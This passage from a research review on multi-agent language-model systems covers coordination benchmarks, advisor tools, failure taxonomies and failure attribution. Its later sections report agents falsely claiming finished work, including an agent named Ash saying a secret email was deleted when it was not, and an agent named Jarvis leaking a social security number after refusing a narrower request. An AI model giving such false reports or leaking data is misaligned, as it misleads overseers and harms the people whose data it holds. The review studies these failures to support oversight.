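Finance Agent suits a team because several agents can research different aspects of a company merger at once, while a single agent searches one at a time. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft. A centralised team gave each of three agents one job, either the recipe, the inventory or the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already read the inventory. When the steps are known in advance, ordinary code can also run them in order, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *LLM-as-Code*.

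The single agent and the teams may not have had equal computing budgets. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial, but they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation can't explain why the teams did worse on PlanCraft, but it could explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

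### The 45% threshold

The team fitted a regression, an equation that estimates a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the design. According to this equation, adding agents starts to lower the score once a single agent scores about 45%. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination remains.

This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each score came from only 20 tasks. Some low single-agent scores were probably due to bad luck, which made them easier for the best of four teams to beat.

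The exact threshold is less certain than the general pattern. It depends on a term for how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. That term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues accounted for correlation between results on the same test, so chance could plausibly explain it. The result they call their most robust rests on a different term, the single agent's score itself, which shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule, since debate raised the average there from 63% to 66%.

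### What the amplification factors measure

In the study's best-known finding, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. Hybrid teams amplified errors 5.1 times and decentralised teams 7.8 times.

Despite the factor of 17, no team could have failed even twice as often as the single agent, because the single agent failed on about 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The four-test averages give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the centralised team.

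The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which the team estimated from the tokens in the transcripts to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are therefore not comparable to Banu's theoretical bound, which concerns the probability of failure. Once the regression included the other measurements, the factors had no significant effect on scores by themselves, but they did have a significant effect in combination with the single agent's score. Designs with higher factors did relatively worse where a single agent did well. Each design had one factor for all six tests, so the data can't show which tasks spread errors most.

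A central check helps because it compares the reports before they enter the result. The independent design doesn't even take a majority vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the combined answer. The table shows the rates of three kinds of error.

| Error | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an earlier fact that the next step needs | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradiction | 16.8% | 9.1% |
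| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% |

The centralised team also took more than twice as many turns, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work. A coordinator can find contradictions and omissions by comparing the reports, but in a questioning loop the same check would still miss errors like the misread clock.

### Strong helpers and strong coordinators

On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues also combined strong and weak models in centralised teams.

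| Strong and weak model | Strong model in all roles | Strong coordinator, weak helpers | Weak coordinator, strong helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

Strong helpers raised scores more than a strong coordinator did in all three pairs. A likely reason is that the helpers search and read the pages, and a coordinator can't use evidence that no helper found. But the differences were only two to five points on a test with 100 tasks, so they may be due to chance. A weak coordinator still lowered the GPT and Gemini teams' scores by 13 or 14 points. The Claude baseline is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 32% for a team made up entirely of the strong model.

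### Predicting the best design

The regression explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) on combinations left out of the fitting. An equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

The full equation nevertheless picked the best design for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 20% for random choice. It can rank the designs correctly while getting their scores wrong. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes the 87% as success on "unseen tasks", but the equation had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks.

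The equation did worse on newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and was wrong for all three. GPT-5.2 scored 39% in a hybrid team, 45% alone and 48% in the best team. The two Gemini models gained 14 points from their best teams, so newer models can still benefit from coordination. A developer would do better to test a single agent and one or two teams on the actual task than to rely on the equation.

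### Choosing, briefing and comparing helpers

Kim and colleagues varied the design of the team, while *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different models coordinate. The coordinator receives only part of each task and cannot use tools or answer by itself. It creates its own helpers, choosing a model for each from a pool of six cheaper ones and writing each helper's role and instructions.

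The benchmark has 400 tasks of eight kinds. In one kind, the coordinator stays at a base on a map hidden by fog. It sends scouts to find keys and open treasure chests, and carriers to bring the chests back, and only delivered chests count toward the score.

GPT-5.4 was the best of ten coordinators, with an average score of 50.5%. The best helper model working alone averaged 24.4%, about half as much. GPT-5.4 scored only about 10% on the treasure hunt and on finding the causes of software failures. The team didn't test GPT-5.4 alone, so its lead over the best helper may come from its own ability rather than from having helpers.

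Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a better comparison because the researchers tested it both as coordinator and alone. It averaged 33.1% as coordinator and 23.8% alone. The researchers also let Haiku revise its own work until it had spent as much money as the average run with a team of models. This raised its score for writing long survey articles from 26.2% to 31.3%, still below the 40.5% it scored as coordinator. Haiku also scored higher as coordinator on multi-document questions and web research, but not on finding the causes of software failures. Some of the gain may come from the helpers' abilities, since Haiku could choose other companies' models.

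A language model graded the coordinators on dividing the task, choosing and briefing helpers, and combining the results. Combining was consistently the weakest skill. A human grader's scores correlated with the model's at about 0.7 to 0.8, so the ranking of skills is fairly credible. The weakness in combining also fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model can obtain useful answers but fail to work out what they imply.

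Gao, Jin and colleagues turned GPT-5.4's earlier runs into workflows, short tips and *model cards*, which describe each helper's strengths and weaknesses in practice. Together these raised GPT-5.4's scores on four kinds of task by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Removing the model cards lowered the scores by 2.5 points on average, more than removing the workflows or the tips did. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. Notes from other kinds of task lowered Haiku's score on web research from 19.1% to between 11.4% and 18.5%. A record of a specialist's performance is therefore probably most useful when it covers the kind of question the coordinator will ask.

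### Directing solvers without solving

In SwarmBench, better helpers can raise the score. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, removed this possibility by using one model in every role. ODSA stands for Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation. Its coordinator never attempts the problem and has three possible actions:

- *Discover* asks a new solver to try the whole problem with an approach that the coordinator describes.
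- *Compare* gives a solver several earlier solutions and asks it to write a better one.
- *Accept* sends a proposed answer to a checker that tries to refute it. If the checker succeeds, its own answer joins the list and the work continues.

The solvers keep no memory between calls. For short-answer problems, another call condenses each solution into numbered steps so that the coordinator's history doesn't grow too long.

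Meng and Zhang compared ODSA with methods that make repeated attempts at about the same total cost. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Model picks the best attempt | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
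| Model writes a new answer from all attempts | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

ODSA averaged 9.0 points more than a single attempt when three results on programming problems are included, at 9 to 22 times the cost. Writing a new answer from all the attempts, without a coordinator, gained 7.4 points. Most of ODSA's benefit therefore came from making extra attempts and combining them. The remaining 1.6 points could be due to chance because there were so few problems.

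When at least one candidate solution was correct, ODSA returned a correct answer about 81% of the time, more often than any other method. But with GPT-OSS, its accuracy implies that it had a correct candidate for only about 62% of the problems, compared with 72% for the method that picks the best attempt.

The coordinator's instructions to solvers had no consistent effect. When Meng and Zhang removed the suggested approaches, accuracy stayed the same for Gemma, fell by 3.3 points for DeepSeek and rose by 7.3 points for GPT-OSS. A solver that receives the whole problem may not need directions, but an image specialist that doesn't receive the user's question at least needs instructions on what to look for.

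### How far the results apply to questioning

Most of the helpers in these experiments are general models with the same access as the single agent. The studies therefore measure the overhead of coordination better than the value of information the coordinator lacks. SwarmBench comes closer to a questioning loop, but its coordinators lack tools and context only because the designers withheld them. It tests how well a model works through other agents, but does not show that this is better than using a single agent.

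The 45% threshold applies to the score of the best single model that can take the hidden input, not to that of a text-only coordinator working alone, which may score low simply because it has no photograph. If the best single model already does well, a specialist will probably add little, as when Agentic-Tx's tools barely helped the best version of Gemini to choose drug candidates.

A questioning loop is sequential, like PlanCraft, because each question can depend on the last answer. But PlanCraft's agents sent messages about an inventory they could all read, whereas a specialist's reply can supply a fact the coordinator could not get otherwise. The losses on PlanCraft are therefore a warning mainly for coordinators that ask about something they could inspect themselves. Even then, asking can be worthwhile if it saves money. Minion gave up some accuracy to cut the cloud model's fees to about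 a thirtieth.

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o using a specialist's reports with GPT-4o working alone, both without the image and with it. Evaluating a questioning system requires both comparisons. On MMMU, the reports raised GPT-4o's score by about four-fifths as much as seeing the images did. The experiment didn't match the computing budgets across the three conditions. A stronger one would give the same coordinator an equal number of tokens in each condition and would also test the specialist alone.

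## Evidence from deployed systems and transcripts

Companies that sell systems with several models publish scores, prices and advice to developers from their own tests, but they rarely publish comparisons with equal computing budgets. Researchers have also read transcripts from working systems to find out how those systems fail.

### A consultation without a question

Anthropic's advisor tool lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one during a long task. The cheaper model acts as the coordinator and searches, edits files and writes the result. The stronger model, the advisor, fills the specialist's role but has no information that the coordinator lacks. It is useful because it reasons better.

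According to Anthropic's documentation, a consultation has four steps:

1. The coordinator calls the advisor as it would call a search engine, but with an empty input. Anything it writes in the input never reaches the advisor.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the tool results and whatever the coordinator has written so far in the current turn.
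3. The advisor writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or search the web.
4. The server removes the advisor's reasoning and adds the advice to the coordinator's history.

Because the coordinator doesn't write a question, it can't presuppose something false, combine several requests into one or leave out a fact the advisor needs. The advisor can also raise a problem that the coordinator would not have asked about.

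The coordinator still influences the advisor through the transcript. If it has blamed a failed test on a spelling mistake, the advisor reads that explanation next to the error message. If it never opened the file with the real fault, the advisor can't open it. Anthropic's suggested instructions also tell the coordinator to consult the advisor again when the advice conflicts with the coordinator's own evidence, and to ask which consideration should decide the matter. Because the input is always empty, this question can reach the advisor only as ordinary text in the transcript, where its wording can mislead as much as in any other system.

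Sending the full transcript also reduces privacy. A coordinator that writes its own question can leave out a customer's name, but the advisor tool forwards the name with everything else. Both models run on Anthropic's service, so no other company receives the data. If a hospital used the same design with an advisor from a second company, that company would receive every patient detail in the transcript.

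Long transcripts cause other problems. If the transcript exceeds the length the advisor can accept, the call fails and the coordinator continues without advice. The developer also pays the advisor's higher rates for every token it reads. If the coordinator consults the advisor when the transcript reaches 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, the advisor reads 150,000 tokens in total, 70,000 of which it has read before, to produce about 2,000 tokens of advice. Developers can pay to keep the earlier text ready for reuse, which Anthropic says breaks even at about three consultations. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its programming assistant, the advisor in that product processes the full transcript anew each time.

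### The reported gains

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced the tool in April with results for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model), Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, which served as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet with the advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. A second model can reduce the total cost if its advice prevents the first from doing a lot of unnecessary work.

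However, the footnotes show that Sonnet could reason in writing before it acted when it ran without the advisor. The version with the advisor had this reasoning turned off and also received special instructions for programming. Turning off the reasoning may explain some of the saving, and the instructions may explain some of the higher score. But a model usually does worse without its reasoning, so the advisor could also have added more than 2.7 points. The published figures can't separate these effects.

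Haiku's result is easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. Reasoning was off in both cases, and with 1,266 questions the difference is far too large to be chance. The advisor couldn't search, so it must have helped Haiku plan its searches or work out answers from pages it had already found. Haiku with the advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task.

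Anthropic recommends that developers also test the stronger model alone, which would show how much of that model's ability the pair keeps. Its documentation now lists much newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. According to the documentation, the benefit shrinks as the coordinator's ability approaches the advisor's. Agentic-Tx showed a similar pattern on two of its tests.

### Choosing the moment

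The coordinator's only decision about a consultation is when to have it, and models often decide badly. Anthropic found that coordinators tend to consult too rarely on programming tasks. It tested a short reminder, which the program adds before the coordinator's second turn if the coordinator hasn't yet consulted the advisor, and a stricter instruction to consult before changing any file. The table shows how these affected the share of tasks completed correctly.

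| Change | Coordinator and task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | About 7 points higher |
| Reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Reminder at turn 2 | Tasks where the first consultation usually came at turn 7 or later | 3 to 4 points lower |
| Strict instruction | Haiku, programming | About 7.5 points higher |
| Strict instruction | Haiku, web browsing | About 4 points lower |
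| Strict instruction | Opus, tasks where it consulted too seldom | 7 to 10 points higher |
| Strict instruction | Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly unchanged |

In attempts with a reminder, Haiku called the advisor immediately 98% of the time and Sonnet 74%. If the coordinator calls before reading the relevant files, the advisor receives a transcript with little in it, and this early call can replace a better one later. When the advisor receives a transcript instead of a question, calling too early has much the same effect as asking a vague question. But Anthropic reports only a correlation between the early reminder and the lower scores, so some other feature of those tasks may have contributed.

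The company also tested limiting the length of the advisor's output, including its reasoning. On hard reasoning problems, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut the average output to about a seventh of its unrestricted length, with no detectable loss of quality. But each setting had only 40 trials, so the test could easily have missed a loss of several points.

All these figures come from internal tests by Anthropic, which sells both models, and outsiders can't repeat them without the same tasks and settings. The unfavourable results are probably more credible, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent them. Developers can also take them as a warning that an instruction that helps one model can worsen another's performance, or the same model's performance on a different task.

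### Advice the developer cannot read

Some advisors, such as Opus 4.8, return their advice to the developer as ordinary text. The newest Opus model returns an encrypted block instead. The developer's program sends this block back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the coordinator. The coordinator can therefore read the advice, but the developer, who is responsible for the system, can't.

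Suppose the coordinator rewrites a working file right after consulting the advisor and breaks it. The developer can see when the consultation took place, how many tokens it used and what the coordinator did next. But the advice is encrypted, so the developer can't tell whether the advisor recommended the rewrite or the coordinator misunderstood a sensible suggestion. Developers who want to read the advice can choose Opus 4.8, but it is less capable than the newer model.

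### Briefing a team of researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes the opposite arrangement, in which a strong model directs weaker ones. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts several helpers. The helpers search in parallel, each with its own history, and send back what they find. Each helper depends on the brief the lead agent writes for it.

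The lead agent's early briefs were too short. When it told helpers to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains, although each had interpreted the request reasonably. Anthropic found that a brief needs to include the objective, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. The advisor tool avoids such misunderstandings by sending the full transcript, but sending it to every helper would be expensive and would not divide the work among them.

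With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%. One question was to find the board members of all the companies in a large stock-market category. Such questions suit a team because the helpers can look up different companies at the same time. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, the design is less effective for closely connected tasks such as programming. This is consistent with the poor results of teams on PlanCraft.

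The gain also required much more computation. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's article, says that agents use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If both figures apply to the same kind of question, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp. A single agent given as many tokens as the team might therefore have closed much of the gap. The 90.2% figure shows that the complete system did better on questions its developer chose, but not that it did better because the work was divided.

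### Fourteen types of failure

A developer's overall score doesn't show why runs failed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using 1,642 transcripts from seven open-source systems. Six experts first read about 150 transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of failures and revised their descriptions until further reading revealed nothing new.

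Three of the experts then labelled the same transcripts separately, five at a time, and discussed their disagreements. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The resulting list had 14 types of failure in three groups. Problems with the system's design, such as repeating steps or ignoring the task's requirements, made up 44% of the failures. Misunderstandings between agents made up 32%, and poor checking or stopping too early made up the remaining 24%.

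OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 when its prompt included examples and 0.58 without them. Even with examples, it missed about 23% of the failures the experts had found, and about 17% of the labels it assigned were wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they judge the same output by the same definitions.

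Six of the 14 types are closely related to questioning. The examples in the table apply them to the York train.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | The coordinator doesn't ask which day the user is travelling |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | The specialist sees a cancellation notice but doesn't mention it |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The coordinator disregards a warning that the clock is hard to read |
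| Stopping too early | 6.2% | The coordinator answers before it has a departure time |
| Missing or incomplete checking | 8.2% | The coordinator never asks about the clock again |
| Incorrect checking | 9.1% | The coordinator repeats the question and takes the same wrong answer as confirmation |

Together these make up about a third of the failures. The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100, so the 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification is a share of the failures found, not of the transcripts.

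In one transcript, an agent that operated a phone app had the login rules, including the required username format. It didn't pass them on to its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. One message from either agent could have prevented the failure, but the system kept trying to log in with the wrong username until the task failed.

Withholding is probably more common than the 0.85% suggests, because a reader can identify it only if the transcript shows that the agent had the information, as it did here with the login rules. If an image specialist noticed a cancellation and didn't report it, the transcript would not show the omission. Cemri and colleagues also warn that information may be missing because the agent withheld it, the other agent ignored it, or the system dropped it from the history.

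The shares also depend on which systems the team studied. Nearly half of the transcripts came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and more than a third came from a system designed for mathematics. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, all long out of date. The list of types still helps in deciding what to look for in a transcript, but the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

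The team's changes to ChatDev are stronger evidence about causes, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. ChatDev's agents already reviewed their work, but often superficially. In one case they approved a chess program that ran but didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6%. One agent had also been ending conversations without its superior's agreement. In another test, giving the superior the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

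### Errors in successful runs

Studying only failures can make a harmless mistake look like a cause. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates and compared those debates with 500 successful ones. For the comparison, the model that labelled the errors was not given the debates' outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

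| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, so finding it in a failed transcript is not evidence that it caused the failure. The last two rows separate the groups much better, partly because of how the errors are defined. A debate that ends with the wrong answer is likely to include a wrong interpretation that nobody corrected, so the label may describe the failure more than its cause.

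*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made a similar comparison using Cemri's 14 failure types and newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps, the most common failure in Cemri's collection, were a much weaker sign that a run had failed. With Gemini, they appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Poor checking therefore remains common with newer models, although this comparison has the same problem, since a check that approves a wrong answer is incorrect by definition.

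Pitre and colleagues also compared systems that differed in only one feature and answered the same questions. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, giving agents a search tool reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams showed less faulty reasoning but more often suppressed a correct answer held by only a minority of agents. These results support adding a specialist that can supply missing evidence, and give little reason to add more models with the same information.

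### False reports of finished work

Benchmark transcripts give little evidence of the failures that users notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find posts that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. It found 4,367, containing 6,623 separate failures, which the team sorted into 23 categories.

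The largest category of failures, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent reported an action that it hadn't taken. For example, one agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. Agents took consequential steps without asking first in 4.2% of the failures, and asked for permission unnecessarily in 1.2%.

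Most of these posts are about people giving tasks to agents, not coordinators questioning specialists. But the person with the 15 files could at least open them and find the error, which a text-only coordinator can't do with a photograph.

We can't infer how common each failure is from its share of the Reddit reports, because people choose what to post about and can report a false statement only after discovering it. The team therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Excessive praise or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it. Across all the categories, frequency on Reddit barely correlated with frequency in the survey.

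The survey also found that users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between a category's severity and how easy it was to notice. Users rated false reports of actions as serious and hard to notice. These ratings include guesses by people who had never knowingly experienced the failure, some of whom may have experienced it without noticing. One participant had learned to read the record of changes to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

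In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) documented a false report by an agent. They gave agents email accounts, file storage and wide control over their own virtual computers, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. One researcher emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret and later to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email program. It then reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

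The reset had deleted only the local setup, so Ash lost access to the mailbox without changing what was in it. Asking Ash whether the email was gone would probably have produced the same false answer. The owner found the error by checking the mailbox without relying on the agent.

In another case, an agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher the social security number in its owner's email, but sent the full email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead. A specialist that protects confidential records may likewise refuse a narrow request for a fact and then reveal it in response to a broader one. The hospital in the earlier example would need to check the specialist's replies for private information, whatever the coordinator had asked.

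Shapira and colleagues invited people to cause trouble and selected the most informative cases. Each case shows that a failure is possible. They didn't try to estimate how often these failures occur in ordinary use, and collecting more cases this way wouldn't give that rate.

### Claims a partner cannot check

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when two agents depend on each other's reports. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same software. Each agent has its own copy of the code and the description of its own feature only. The agents can message each other, but neither can see the other's copy. A program then merges their changes and tests both features.

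Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. The single agent had both descriptions and one copy of the code, so it never had to learn about a partner's work through messages. As in SwarmBench, the designers divided the information, so the result doesn't apply to cases where no single model has access to everything.

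The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, about a third of it on questions. They made fewer conflicting edits than agents that couldn't communicate, but didn't succeed significantly more often. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged successfully, but the software failed its tests.

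In another task, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agent's partner had relied on the report and had no way to test it. In a third, one agent asked which of two approaches the other preferred and received no reply, and both continued with assumptions that might not match. The team examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to agents that disregarded what their partner had told them, 32% to broken promises, and 26% to poor communication such as unanswered questions.

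Pairs that avoided conflicting edits sent about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 in pairs that had conflicts. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a symptom of trouble rather than a cure. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show that asking fewer questions would help. Agents in difficulty may ask more because they need to, and might do worse if they couldn't. These agents were also equal partners that could have announced their plans at the start. Announcing a plan wouldn't tell a coordinator without the photograph what the photograph shows, so it would still need to ask.

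The successful pairs made more specific statements, averaging 32.6 references to line numbers, compared with 22.5 in the other pairs. The team suggests that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so a partner can check a claim without access to the other copy. Specialists that read documents or databases could do the same by returning the exact passage or record with their answer.

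## Evidence on oversight

Questioning specialists in plain language should also make it easier for a person to check a run's claims later, because each claim in the result comes from a named specialist's answer to a specific question. A reviewer who doubts that the woman must wait three hours and fifty-five minutes for the York train can trace the figure to an answer about the clock and another about the departure board, then check both against the photograph. If a single model had looked at the photograph and written only the waiting time, the reviewer would have no clock reading to check.

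Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish explanations that provide testable evidence from stories that only rationalise an outcome. A clock reading is testable by someone who has the photograph.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of what the models wrote may not show what the specialist relied on. An image model asked the time shown on a clock might answer "ten past ten" because of the position of the hands, or because clocks in advertisements usually show about that time. The reviewer could ask the specialist which it was, but the reply would be written after the event and might be a rationalisation.

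The record also omits questions that were never asked. The York transcript doesn't mention cancellations, so a reviewer would have to think of them unprompted.

The transcript also does not show why the coordinator accepted an answer. The apparent source of a statement can matter as much as its content. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that placed the same wrong claims in a model's own reasoning and in messages labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which the model openly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the label. A reviewer who read only the claim and the coordinator's next message could easily miss the label's influence.

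Many logs contain much less than a full transcript. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log a model needs to find the origin of a failure. In each simulated run, a system had to update one record, such as a customer's order. The researchers made one component pass on a reference to a different but valid record. Several steps later, the system updated that record without any error message, and a final check detected the mismatch.

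Five leading models tried to find the step where the wrong reference had entered. With the full log, they succeeded in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When the log contained only the fields that fit a widely used standard for recording software activity, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. Removing only the chosen references from the full log reduced every model's score to zero. The test design partly guarantees a low score, because the runs came in pairs that looked identical without those references.

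The team also gave the models logs that fitted two origins equally well, so the right response was to abstain. Telling the models to name an origin only if the evidence supported it reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models. The other two named an origin every time. A developer who uses a model to review logs may therefore get a confident answer that the log doesn't support.

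If a questioning system's log listed only which models ran, for how long and whether each call succeeded, the York run would look flawless. The log also needs to record the wording of each question and answer, and the part of the photograph or document each answer came from.

### Finding the model and the step at fault

*Failure attribution* means finding which model caused a wrong result and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of whether language models can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the York example, the decisive step is the clock reading.

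*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in the log of a failed multi-agent run. The model saw the whole log at once, saw it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. In the part of the dataset with short runs, which average nine steps, a random guess would find the right step about 11% of the time.

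Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. The long runs average 29 steps.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
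| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages for long runs imply that there were only 28 of them, so a single run changes a model's score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models means little. The drop from short to long runs is more reliable, since all five models found the right step less often in long runs.

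Other researchers have tried to improve the method instead of the model. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model work through a log in four stages:

1. It links each step to the later steps that use its content, such as a calculation that uses a retrieved figure.
2. It flags steps that may have broken the requirements of the task.
3. It traces each flagged step back to its sources and forward to its effects.
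4. It compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one example, a system had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A search agent retrieved a correct table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent replaced that film in the top ten with the one ranked just below it, and counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA linked the table, the comparison and the final count, and correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error.

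On Who&When, DeFA identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of cases and the right step in up to 52.7%. With the same underlying model, the best rival methods reached 63.6% and 43.5%. DeFA scored 85.4% and 80.3% on a sample from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its developers created these failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. Inserted errors are probably much easier to find than natural ones, because a simple method that reads the whole log at once found the right step in about 70% of that sample, compared with 18% on Who&When.

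Failure attribution can be useful even when it is often wrong. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same process without the diagnoses. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to trace failures, and its feedback improved existing systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

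### Incomplete logs and uncertain causes

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They collected 220 failures with complete logs, including instructions, inputs and tool results. An agent that could search these logs found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, but only 17% when the team hid the inputs and the system description. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

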